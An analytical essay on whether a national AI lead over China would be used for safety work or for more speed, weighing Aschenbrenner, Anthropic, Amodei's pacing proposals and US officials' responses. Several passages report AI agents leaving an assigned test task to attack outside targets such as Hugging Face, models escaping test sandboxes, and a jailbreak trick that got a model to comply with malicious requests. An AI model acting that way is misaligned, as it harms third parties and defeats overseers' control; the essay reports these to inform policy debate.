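# Whether a national AI lead is spent on safety or on further speed

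## The claim and the terms it uses

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) is a book-length essay on artificial intelligence and national security. It argues that AI could match human researchers and engineers by 2027 and become superintelligent, meaning far more capable than any person, by the end of the decade. It urges the United States to reach superintelligence well ahead of China, partly for safety. Aschenbrenner argues that a country with a long lead can give up part of it at the most dangerous moment and use the time to make sure that its AI systems stay under control. If its lead is short, it can't do this, because any delay might let its rival overtake it.

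The claim is about what a long lead would make possible. It leaves open whether the people who hold the lead would use it for safety or for something else, such as getting further ahead.

### The essay and its readers

Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in 2023 and worked on a team that studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. The company fired him in April 2024, officially for leaking internal information. According to Fortune (2025), he says that he only shared a planning document on safety and security with three outside researchers, and that he was really fired over a memo warning that foreign spies could steal the company's work. OpenAI denies that his security warnings led to his dismissal. He published the 165-page essay online that June and launched a hedge fund of the same name.

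It spread quickly among technology founders, investors, policymakers and national security officials, and Ivanka Trump, Donald Trump's daughter, praised it on social media. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had worked at OpenAI in the same period, told Fortune that he had expected some general or security official to read it and decide that it required action. It was less new to people in the field. One AI governance expert said that Aschenbrenner had taken the common wisdom of the leading AI companies and packaged it for everyone else.

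In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a related idea its top annual recommendation. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that the commission wanted a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI at least as good as people at every kind of mental work. Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios (2025) that it was critical for the United States to move first, and that the government could pursue this through contracts with AI companies.

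It is hard to say how much of this goes back to Aschenbrenner. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how the government might set up and secure such a program, notes that Silicon Valley had discussed the idea for years and that it reached the mainstream with his essay. The commission's phrase covers only half of his argument. It calls for getting to AGI first but does not mention slowing down once ahead. Aaronson worried about something like this, telling Fortune that even if Aschenbrenner did not believe in accelerating at all costs, people who did would use the essay.

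Some AI safety researchers valued the attention that the essay brought to predictions they shared. Others thought Aschenbrenner had turned their case for caution into a pitch to investors. One former OpenAI researcher said that many who agreed with Aschenbrenner's arguments still disapproved of his stoking a race with China.

Trent Kannegieter's *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024) instead criticized the timetable, arguing that AI models could not reason and that their factual errors would soon make an AI working as a researcher useless. That argument looks weaker now that AI systems do a good deal of research work at the leading companies. He also warned that leaders who think a contest is existential and will be settled in the next few years could justify almost anything to win. This warning applies whether or not AGI comes in 2027. If he is right, the more firmly a government believes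 the essay's premises, the harder it will be for that government to do what Aschenbrenner wants at the critical moment.

Aschenbrenner has not softened his forecasts. His fund lost 65% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Dina (2026) in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*, but in his November letter explaining the loss he still predicted superintelligence in two years. The Economist's *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s letter is wacky—and important* (2026) presents the letter as a sign of how far Silicon Valley and Wall Street have diverged. He has bet a lot of money on fast AI progress, which may influence what he writes about its pace. His claim about leads and safety has to be judged on other grounds.

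### Basic terms

A *frontier lab* is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the usual American examples.

*Compute* means the computer chips and processing that a lab uses to train, study and run its models. Aschenbrenner estimated in 2024 that the compute behind leading models was roughly tripling each year, and that better algorithms contributed a gain of about the same size. A lab never has as much compute as it wants, so it has to divide what it has between capability research, which makes models able to do more, and safety research, which makes them easier to trust and control.

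*Alignment* is making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Developers made ChatGPT usable by having people rate its various answers as good or bad, then using training to reinforce the good ones. In the essay's chapter *IIIc. Superalignment*, Aschenbrenner explains that this method fails when people can't judge what the model produces. If a model writes a million lines of code in a programming language it invented, a human rater can't tell whether the code contains a security flaw, so training can't penalize the flaw. He separates this technical problem from the dispute over which values an AI system ought to have. Developers need a way to instill any value, even one as simple as "follow the law", and he argues that nobody yet has a way to do this for systems much smarter than people.

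*Recursive self-improvement* refers to AI systems doing a growing share of the research that produces their successors. Better systems speed up the research, which produces better systems sooner. Extremely fast progress of this kind is usually called an *intelligence explosion*. In Aschenbrenner's version, automated researchers make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. The early part of this process has begun. *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* (晓静, 2026), an article for the Chinese company Tencent's technology news service, reports that OpenAI's research staff now use about eight working days of AI agents' labor for each human working day, up from 0.7 in May 2025. It also reports an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, that by October 2026 Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as before. METR attributed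 about 80% of the speed-up to AI help with research.

*Export controls* here are US and allied restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. They affect a lead by restricting the follower, since they limit the compute that Chinese developers can buy or build.

*Distillation* can shrink a lead even while the leader is working at full speed. A developer sends large numbers of questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers, which lets it copy part of the leader's progress without repeating all the research. *Situational Awareness* is mainly concerned with the theft of algorithms or model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the finished model. Distillation requires no theft of that kind. In *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, Elbaum (2026) warns that adversaries can learn from the publicly released models underlying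 the US military's systems without breaching the systems themselves.

*Pacing* means deliberately running frontier AI research below its maximum speed without stopping it. A pause stops the research temporarily.

### Whose lead it is, and how to spend it

A *national lead* is how far the best AI developer in one country is ahead of the best developer in a rival country. The usual unit is months of progress, so a 12-month lead means the rival, at its normal pace, would need a year to reach the leader's current level. A *lab's lead* is how far one developer is ahead of its nearest competitor, which may be in the same country.

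A lab's lead and a country's lead can change separately. Situational Awareness says that OpenAI seemed far ahead of Google when ChatGPT came out in late 2022, but that Google was competing seriously a year and a half later. OpenAI had lost much of its lead, but this didn't reduce the United States' lead over China, since both companies are American.

*Spending a lead* means giving up some or all of a margin over a rival in exchange for something else, such as time for safety work. Aschenbrenner writes of being able to "cash in" parts of the lead. Suppose one country is 12 months ahead and its rival keeps making one month of progress every month. The table shows where five courses of action would leave the two countries after six months, measured from the rival's starting point.

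| What the leader does for six months | Leader's position | Rival's position | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops capability research | 12 | 6 | 6 months |
| Paces its research at half speed | 15 | 6 | 9 months |
| Moves compute to safety research, and capability progress falls by a third | 16 | 6 | 10 months |
| Continues at full speed | 18 | 6 | 12 months |
| Continues, and its own AI systems make research 1.5 times as fast | 21 | 6 | 15 months |

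A country that stops altogether for six months is still six months ahead at the end. Moving compute away from capability research reduces its lead by less, though how much less depends on how far that research slows when it loses chips, and the one-third in the table is only an assumption. A country that continues at full speed keeps its whole lead, and the lead grows each month if its AI systems are speeding up its research.

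The table calculates the lead after *t* months as *L* + (*s* − *r*)*t*, where *L* is the starting lead in months, and *s* and *r* are the speeds of the leader and the rival, with 1 as the normal pace. If the rival works at the normal pace, a full stop uses up a 12-month lead in 12 months, and research at half speed uses it up in 24. If distillation or its own automated research lets the rival move at 1.5 times the normal pace, the six-month stop reduces the 12-month lead to three months instead of six.

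The example also treats the leading country as a single developer. Suppose instead that it has two frontier labs, one 12 months ahead of the foreign rival and the other 11. The first lab stops for six months to work on safety, while the second lab and the rival continue. The second lab is still 11 months ahead of the rival, so the country has used only one month of its lead on safety. The first lab is now five months behind the second, which has the most advanced system in the country.

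### What has to be true

Five conditions have to hold for a national lead to produce safer AI in the way Aschenbrenner describes. After the main arguments for and against the claim, later sections test these conditions in the order given here.

1. **A real lead exists.** The best developer in the leading country has to be ahead by a margin that matters, on a measure that captures what its rival can do. A gap on published tests may be misleading if either side keeps its strongest models to itself.
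2. **The lead survives a slowdown.** The follower must not catch up during the time that the leader gives away. This depends on the rival's own speed, and on how well export controls and security against theft and distillation hold while the leader waits.
3. **Someone has the authority to slow every leading lab.** As the two-lab example shows, one company's restraint does little if its competitors at home continue. The authority might be a government's, or it might come from an agreement among the companies.
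4. **That person or body chooses to use it.** The power to slow down is equally a power to refuse. Whoever holds it will hear arguments for pressing on, some of them about safety too, since a larger lead now could pay for a longer delay later.
5. **The time gained makes AI safer.** Researchers need to be able to turn extra months, or extra compute, into systems that are more reliable. If the important problems only show up in models that do not exist yet, a delay before anyone builds those models may achieve little.

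The claim fails if any one of its five conditions fails, so it can be less likely to hold than any single condition suggests. If each condition had an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones did, all five would have about a one in three chance of holding.

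## The case that a lead makes room for safety work

Aschenbrenner's argument starts from military power. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the US-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and roughly matched the coalition in troops and tanks, but its technology was 20 to 30 years behind. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. If AI can give one country that kind of advantage, no government will willingly let a rival get it first, even if it doubts the safety of its own systems.

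### Two months or two years

Aschenbrenner expects the hardest safety problems to come during the intelligence explosion, when researchers would have little time to check that they can control each new system. At that point, a leader might have to stop for about six months to get better assurance that its systems are safe, or it could continue while using a large share of its compute for alignment research.

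If a country with a two-month lead paused for six months, it would end up four months behind a rival that kept working at the normal pace, while a country with a two-year lead would still be 18 months ahead. If Aschenbrenner is right about the intelligence explosion, the difference is even greater. A rival two months behind would enter its own explosion two months into the pause and could make years of progress before the leader resumed, while a rival two years behind would still be doing research at an ordinary speed when the pause ended.

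He concludes that a country with a lead of only two months has no margin for safety and would almost certainly race through the explosion. He adds that a rival willing to take less care could move faster, particularly if it had stolen the leader's automated researcher. This is why he wants the labs to improve their security before anything else.

*2028* (May 2026), a policy paper by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, extends the argument to product releases and regulation. It describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones and the lead is growing. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic thinks the United States may be able to secure the longer lead if it closes the gaps in its export controls and stops Chinese labs from distilling American models. If it doesn't, and the race is close, Anthropic expects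 companies in both countries to feel more pressure to release models without careful safety testing, and governments to hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.

Anthropic follows this prediction with figures about Chinese labs. In 2025, only three of the 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluation results. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI models, found that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its refusals. The American models in the comparison complied with 8%. These figures are good reasons to worry about a Chinese lab reaching the frontier first, but they are weaker evidence that close competition makes labs careless, because the American labs were in the same competition and did much better.

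The paper contains a more useful example, although Anthropic includes it mainly to show how fast AI is advancing. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find weaknesses in software and combine them into an attack without human help. Firefox's developers then used it to fix more security bugs in one month than they had fixed in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into important American systems. Being ahead did give defenders some time, but Anthropic provided that time by restricting access to a finished model, which a lab can do while its research continues at full speed.

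### When to make a deal

Aschenbrenner calls it fanciful to hope that a treaty could make time for safety work by freeing both countries from the fear of being overtaken. He argues that a government that takes AI seriously enough to worry about losing control of it will also see that its economic and military position depends on AI. He contrasts AI with the nuclear arms control of the 1980s, when the United States and the Soviet Union made large cuts but kept thousands of weapons each, so neither could gain much by secretly building a few more. With AI, a country that secretly went back to full speed might get a decisive advantage within months, so each side would be tempted to do this and would fear that the other was about to.

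Aschenbrenner therefore wants the United States to offer China a deal only when it is clear that America will win. China would accept safety norms and limits on the spread of dangerous technology. In return, the United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. His model is the agreement to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, in which countries got help with civilian nuclear technology and American military power backed the rules.

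Anthropic also thinks that talks will go best when the United States has a large advantage, though it supports discussions with Chinese safety experts in the meantime. Unlike Aschenbrenner, it expects a continuing contest for advantage that neither side wins for good, so it considers the word "race" misleading. If Anthropic is right, the United States may never reach the point Aschenbrenner is waiting for, when it has clearly won and can safely offer terms.

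Both also assume that China would respond to weakness by negotiating. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China won't agree to any pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place, and that the United States will have to use threats to get one that binds both sides. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) warns that an overwhelming American lead could make China think it has little time left to act. It cites a March 2025 FP Analytics report, which warned that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were close to AGI, they might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American AI effort before the advantage became lasting.

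Aschenbrenner sees this danger too. He expects countries to have a strong incentive to disable each other's computing clusters, and he wants to offer China a deal partly to avoid a last attempt at sabotage. Anthropic more optimistically assumes that an overwhelming advantage would deter aggression. That may be true once China has accepted the lead, but it is harder to believe while the lead is still growing and China could still act to stop it.

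### Amodei's three steps

Four months after the *2028* paper, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for the whole industry to improve its models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Puel (2026) notes in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* that in January Amodei had still thought slowing down was basically impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies slowed.

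Amodei gave two reasons for the change. First, since about the summer, AI had been helping to build its successors quickly enough that people might lose the ability to understand and control them. Second, in July, OpenAI's agents left their assigned task during a test and attacked outside targets, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group of agents that behaved no better could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet.

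Aschenbrenner would save the delay for a critical moment in the future. Amodei thinks it is already time to start, partly because today's models are capable enough for researchers to learn a lot from studying them. He would let companies keep training new models, but he wants them to take long enough over each one to align and safeguard it, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have done so. He proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order.

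The first is for each frontier lab to give a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access employees have. The team would check whether the lab was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how the lab trains them. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors. Under the terms described in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026), Anthropic can't edit the evaluators' findings, except to remove material for reasons such as security or commercial confidentiality, and the evaluators can say publicly if a removal mattered.

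In the second step, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some of these agreements may break competition law, so they would need government support. Amodei also wants regulation that covers every American frontier lab, Parekh reports, so that no lab falls behind by slowing down. He favors capability checkpoints, such as requiring a lab to get a model's alignment certified before release once the model could break out of the isolated environments that developers commonly use for testing. He thinks checkpoints are harder to game than limits on training compute or on how much a lab uses AI in its own research.

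Checkpoints at release come too late to slow recursive self-improvement, which takes place inside the lab, where a model can speed up research for months before any customer uses it. To slow this process, a checkpoint would also have to apply to internal use.

The third step is an agreement with authoritarian governments, above all China's. In Parekh's account, Amodei considers four possibilities. He thinks that a ban on using AI to make biological weapons is feasible, and that a global body could test models before release but would find it hard to enforce its standards. He considers a full pause unlikely any time soon. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement falls in between, and he calls it just on the edge of possible. He compares it to the SALT agreements of the 1970s, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped their long-range nuclear missiles.

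This speed limit is the sort of treaty that Aschenbrenner expects to fail. Whether it could work depends on how quickly inspectors would notice a violation and how far ahead the violator could get in that time. The SALT comparison is only partly encouraging, because satellites could count missile silos but can't see what the chips in a data center are computing.

### Whether pacing uses up the lead

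Aschenbrenner treats the lead as time that can be used for safety work. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers the time they need "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States’ lead in AI". Whether Amodei is right depends on who coordinates the pacing.

If every American frontier lab slows by the same amount, their order stays the same, and none of them loses its commercial position to another. But the national lead stays the same only if Chinese labs slow equally. A 12-month lead would shrink to six months if American labs worked at half speed for a year while Chinese labs continued at their normal pace. It would shrink to nine months if tighter export controls held the Chinese labs to three-quarters of that pace.

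Amodei accepts this later in the essay, where, as Bauschard reports, he argues that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead, because Chinese projects could pull ahead if democracies slowed by more. So his second step, taken alone, would spend the lead much as Aschenbrenner proposed. The United States would keep its lead only if China also slowed down, or if the United States found some other way to slow China. This is why Amodei, who asks American labs to slow down, also asks the government to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, and to crack down on smuggling, distillation and the theft of model weights.

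*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". These two requests are not easy to combine, because China would have to agree to limit its own research while the United States was trying to keep it behind. If Salib is right about what China will accept, the United States may have to choose between protecting its lead and getting the agreement that would let it slow down without losing any of it.

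If the United States slows down now and uses six months of its 12-month lead on the problems of 2026, it will have only six left for the later systems that worry Aschenbrenner most. That could still be a good use of the time, because labs that learn to control their models early may need a shorter delay at the end. Waiting for the perfect moment to slow down is also risky because nobody may recognize it.

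### Why a long lead might go unused

Aschenbrenner, Anthropic and Amodei all argue that a wide lead would be beneficial because a close race is dangerous. But even if a narrow lead makes caution impossible, a wide one won't necessarily produce it. Similarly, a company that can afford a safety program may give the money to its shareholders instead.

Aschenbrenner, Anthropic and Amodei conclude that a lead makes room for safety work. That would follow if fear of China were the main thing preventing American developers from slowing down, but all three mention other pressures that would remain even if China were two years behind. Aschenbrenner expects a longer lead to bring greater military dominance, which is a reason to keep extending it. Anthropic looks forward to rapid economic growth and customers around the world. Amodei warns of a race to the bottom driven by commercial incentives, and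 he also hopes that AI will cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

In Anthropic's favorable scenario for 2028, the United States is 12 to 24 months ahead, its lead is still growing, and American labs are releasing models far more capable than their previous ones. Democracies have "breathing room" to set rules and norms for AI, but no lab or government in the scenario gives up any of the lead.

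The argument can still hold in a weaker form. If a close race rules out caution almost completely, even a modest chance of caution with a wide lead is an improvement. Whether a lead helps in this way depends on how the country gets it. Export controls and measures against distillation widen the gap by slowing the follower, so they don't bring the most dangerous systems any closer. Building bigger computing clusters and automating research widen it by speeding up the leader, so the country reaches the dangerous stage sooner. Amodei sees the same tension for a single company. He thinks the leading lab has the most influence over how carefully other labs work, but admits that being ahead also accelerates the field.

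Aschenbrenner proposes little to ensure that the leader would use its time well. He hopes for a "solemn exercise" of American leadership. Elsewhere in *Situational Awareness* he expects the US government to take charge of developing superintelligence, which would at least give someone the authority to order a delay. But the same officials would be responsible for beating China, and he doesn't explain what would make them choose to delay.

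In its paper, Anthropic asks policymakers to tighten chip controls, act against distillation and promote exports of American AI. None of these measures would commit anyone to slowing down. They would also help Anthropic's business, since Chinese labs compete with it and learn from its models. That doesn't make the proposals wrong, but Anthropic has an obvious reason to ask for the lead and less reason to ask for limits on how it uses that lead.

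Amodei goes furthest toward closing the gap. Embedded evaluators could reveal whether a lab was keeping its promises, and rules that covered every lab would remove the disadvantage of slowing down alone. In November he outlined legislation that included speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes and agrees with his answer to people who fear that such a law would help China, which is that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. This argument uses the lead to justify a particular law, which would replace reliance on the leader's good intentions with a legal obligation.

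Until such a law exists, much depends on the evaluators, and Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that they will be enough. Amodei compares them to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors are effective only because serious government penalties back them up. An evaluator such as METR could tell the public that a lab was moving too fast, but it couldn't make the lab slow down. Karpf also points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's public share offering. Amodei's plan partly answers the objection about penalties, since he wants governments to require embedded evaluators at other companies, and legislation could attach penalties. A longer lead might make such a law easier to pass by weakening the fear of falling behind, but Congress would still have to support it.

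## The case for using the lead to stay ahead

After Amodei called for pacing in September 2026, President Trump and Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, replied that the United States had to stay ahead of China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, a technology investor who co-chairs a White House advisory council on science and technology, told the AI companies that they could slow down on their own if they were worried.

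The administration's AI Action Plan, published more than a year earlier in July 2025, describes AI as a race for global dominance and predicts that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will "set global AI standards and reap broad economic and military ...". The plan recommends research on how AI models work and how to control them, and government testing of frontier models for national security risks. It doesn't suggest that the country should ever slow down to let this work catch up.

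### Reasons to press on

On September 13, a reporter asked Trump whether the AI industry should slow down or face regulation. He answered that the United States was leading China and added, "frankly, I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, Associated Press). Aschenbrenner believes that superintelligence could be militarily decisive. If they are right, coming second by even a few months could be a disaster.

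People who want to press on also point out that a lead is easy to lose. Johnson told CNN that Congress could not impose a moratorium "because China will overlap us" (*Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race*, 2026). In the summer of 2026, Chinese companies released several strong open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes a JPMorgan analysis that placed these models close to the American frontier at a much lower price. With rivals that close, even a short pause could use up the whole lead.

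China might not slow down if the United States did. Amodei told CBS News that this was the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal. Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecom analyst, told Global Times that American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". Ma doesn't speak for the Chinese government, but officials who share this view would have little reason to match an American slowdown, since they would doubt it was real.

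In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) argues that a country can win either by reaching superintelligence first or by making the open-weight model that everyone else builds on. He thinks China is already ahead in open-weight models, and notes that people downloaded the Chinese model Qwen three billion times in six months. In his view, Amodei's plan would make it harder for American companies to compete because it requires an owner who can withdraw a dangerous model, and nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. This is a problem for Amodei's checkpoints, but American companies could close the gap in open-weight models by releasing more of their existing models openly, without training more powerful ones any faster.

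Trump also said that winning would help address the risks of AI. The best version of this argument is that stronger models are better at defense and safety research. Firefox's bug fixes with Claude Mythos Preview are a good reason to build such a model before a rival does, but a weaker reason to start on the next one immediately, because developers could first use the model they already have for defense and alignment.

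### Leaving it to the companies

Johnson said on September 15 that AI companies "can self-regulate" and should slow down if they wanted to, but that a moratorium would make the United States "lose our edge to China", according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). These positions are hard to reconcile, because if American labs stopped work for six months, China would gain just as much ground whether Congress or the labs had made the decision.

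Johnson may not expect the labs to stop. Bessent had another reason for leaving the decision to them. Pringle (2026) reports in *If AI is going to destroy humanity* that Bessent told CNBC the labs were warning of an extinction-level event while asking the government to relieve them of liability. He refused, and said of the labs, "They can slow down any time they want to." Bessent has a point, because a company that has to pay for the damage it causes has a reason to be careful. But liability is a poor deterrent against the worst cases, in which the damage would far exceed what any company could pay.

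Sacks wrote that the easiest way for AI leaders not to build superintelligence was to "agree not to build it". But Amodei was asking for an agreement among the labs, and he wanted the government's help because competition law might forbid one.

Trump went further in a social media post on September 14. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies (Chitwood, 2026, *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed*). If Trump is right about the government's powers, it could already make the labs slow down, and the main obstacle is that he doesn't want to.

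This case leaves room for some safety measures. Johnson told reporters that "you need independent auditors" and transparency from AI developers. Two weeks later he said of the guardrails under discussion, "I hope it's voluntary", according to Political Wire's *Mike Johnson Hopes AI Guardrails Are ‘Voluntary’* (2026). Whether the race with China justifies keeping them voluntary depends on how much requiring them would slow developers down.

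### How much safety rules cost

In November 2025 the blogger Scott Alexander tried to estimate how much safety measures would reduce the American lead in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He began with compute. He thought the United States had about ten times as much as China, and that this gave it a lead of one to two years.

Alexander then looked at what safety advocates were asking for. The main bills at the time, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, called for the largest AI companies to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and tell the government about any that could. He put the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, another nonprofit that tests models, at $5 million and $15 million, and assumed that a large company would pay $25 million for the same work. Training a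 next-generation model might cost $25 billion or more, so the testing would add about a thousandth to the cost.

People at AI labs told Alexander that the larger burdens would be complexity, staff and delay, and suggested 1% of training costs instead. He added another 1% for outside audits and a way to verify where chips are, which he expected advocates to ask for next. A 2% increase in costs would reduce the American advantage from 10 times China's compute to about 9.8 times.

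The table converts these figures into time using Alexander's estimate that a tenfold advantage is worth 12 to 24 months, and the assumption that each further doubling of compute adds the same amount of time.

| Change | American compute advantage afterwards | Lead lost |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules add 2% to costs | 9.8 times | 3 to 6 days |
| Safety rules add 10% to costs | 9.1 times | 2 to 4 weeks |
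| Ten sets of rules each add 10% | 3.9 times | 5 to 10 months |
| Chip sales to China cut the advantage | 2 times | 8 to 17 months |
| American labs stop for six months | 10 times | 6 months |

Even if Alexander's estimate is five times too low, the rules would delay the United States by less than about a month. His worst case is ten sets of rules, and he accepts that a burden of that size could decide a close race.

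Chip sales could do more damage to the lead than any of the safety rules Alexander considered. He cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. Allowing direct sales of advanced chips could cut that to about twice as much. He complains that some of the loudest opponents of safety rules, including Sacks, also wanted to loosen the controls on chips. Supporters of chip sales reply that the sales keep China from developing its own chips, but Alexander doubts this, because China has often bought foreign technology and then made its own version.

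### Krishnan's reply

The essayist Rohit Krishnan agrees with most of these points but not with the conclusion. In *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, he argues that a company can't confine the effects of safety work to a small, separate budget, because employees across the company work more slowly when they have to wait for approvals, change their plans and attend to legal risks. He gives the example of Facebook's legal department, which has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, but which he thinks slows the business by far more than that.

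He also expects the rules to grow, as financial regulation did after 2008 and aviation security after the September 11 attacks. He doubts Alexander's assumption that China is content to follow closely and focus on applying AI. The head of DeepSeek has said he believes in superintelligence, and the Chinese government can redirect a lot of money quickly if it changes its mind.

Krishnan is probably right that the direct cost is too low a measure. But Alexander's 1% already allows for complexity and delay, though it is based on guesses by a few people at AI labs, and Krishnan offers no figure. Under the table's assumptions, rules would have to raise the cost of progress by about 10% to 20% to use up one month of the lead, which is five to ten times Alexander's total. The example of Facebook's lawyers doesn't show whether safety rules would come close to that. As Krishnan acknowledges, Facebook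 presumably keeps its lawyers because they prevent enough trouble to be worth the delay.

Safety rules could also help the United States stay ahead. Alexander notes that SB 53 requires large developers to report how they protect unreleased model weights from theft, and that chip tracking would make smuggling harder. Krishnan accepts that better security might help, but thinks labs already have a strong reason to protect models worth billions of dollars, and that Chinese progress doesn't depend much on theft.

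### Why a delay is different

Alexander's arithmetic doesn't cover a delay of several months. The rules in his estimate require money, staff and chips, and a rich country with ten times its rival's compute can supply more of all three. It can't make up lost time the same way. If American labs stop capability research for six months, they still own ten times as many chips afterward, but China has had six months to catch up. The stop uses up about 30 to 60 times as much of the lead as the 2% increase in costs does.

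Alexander deliberately leaves out the case of the United States pausing alone, because most people who want a pause want China to pause too. He quotes Pause AI, which he considers the most extreme activist group in this debate, and even it asks mainly for an international pause under a treaty. His result is therefore a good answer to the claim that testing and disclosure would lose the race, but not to Johnson's objection to a moratorium. It also doesn't show that the United States could safely take the six-month pause that Aschenbrenner has in mind.

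It does, however, weaken the case for keeping audits and transparency voluntary. If they set the country back a few days or even weeks, Congress could require them without giving China much help. There may be other good reasons to keep them voluntary, such as the risk of writing bad rules too early, but those have little to do with the size of the lead.

### How big a lead would be enough

Krishnan comes closest to naming a condition for slowing down. If AI will go through recursive self-improvement and the race is close, he thinks that "every month matters" and that rules that slow the United States down could be a disaster. If the country instead has a durable advantage, such as ten times as much compute, and the quality of models matters more than how widely people use them, he thinks being six months slower might be fine.

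A reader commenting on his essay questions whether every month would matter even in a close race. The first country to reach recursive self-improvement would be far ahead in capability but perhaps only a few months ahead in time, and a rival whose systems improved faster could still overtake it. If the rival started three months later and its capabilities grew 10% faster, it would catch up 33 months after the leader started. The possibility of catching up is only partly reassuring, because the leader could do a lot in 33 months to protect its position, such as buying up most of the world's chips.

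The officials are much less specific. Bessent said America's "biggest risk" in AI is China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In November he said that the need to manage new kinds of risk would grow as superintelligence advanced, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That suggests he might accept more safeguards when AI becomes more capable, but he didn't connect this to the size of the American lead. The talks with China he was describing include no commitment to slow down.

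A serious accident might change more minds than a longer lead. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) judges that major AI safety legislation is unlikely before such an accident. The attack on Hugging Face in July wasn't enough, and Bessent responded that OpenAI's management was responsible for it.

In these statements, none of Trump, Johnson, Bessent or Sacks says how long a lead America would need before it could use some of it for safety. Trump cites America's lead as a reason to keep going, and he would presumably want to go even faster if it were behind. The Action Plan's opening statement, published under his name, calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", but a government can always find some way in which its dominance could be challenged.

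A government could easily calculate the lead it needs by adding the longest delay it might need to the lead it wants to keep afterwards. Six months of safety work and a six-month reserve would require a 12-month lead, or 15 months if the rival might move at one and a half times its normal pace during the delay. Taken literally, "whoever wins AI wins" implies that the reserve could be small, since winning by a month would be as good as winning by a year. But if every extra month of lead brings more military and economic power, the country will always have a reason to keep its lead, and no lead will ever seem large enough for it to slow down.

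## The case that the lead will go to speed and an agreement is needed

A month after *Situational Awareness* appeared, Gideon Futerman, a researcher at Oxford, argued in *Against Aschenbrenner*, posted under the username Deogin (2024), that a country that built a lead to beat its rival would find it very hard to slow down afterward. Katzke and Futerman (2024) then argued in *The Manhattan Trap* that the race itself would be so dangerous that the United States and China would both do better to agree not to race.

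People who hold this view think that an effort built to win will favor speed. Its leaders will doubt that their lead is big enough, and the closer they get to superintelligence, the more they will think they have to lose by slowing down. People who hold this view also expect the rival to do what it can to avoid being left behind for good. They conclude that neither country can safely slow down without some assurance that the other will too.

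### An effort built to win

Deogin starts from securitization theory, which studies how governments come to treat something as a matter of national security. Someone with authority declares that an issue threatens the country's survival, the relevant audience agrees, and the government can then do things that ordinary politics would not allow. The amount of harm doesn't determine which issues are treated this way. If pollution from a foreign power station killed ten people a year across the border, nobody would expect their government to bomb the station, but bombing might seem reasonable if a missile had killed five.

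Aschenbrenner wants the US government to see superintelligence this way. Deogin objects that the government couldn't easily stop doing so. Once officials think survival depends on being first, "logics of survival and supremacy will dominate" even if the country is well ahead. To use its lead for safety, the country would have to stop treating AI as a contest for survival, but it would have needed that attitude to build the lead.

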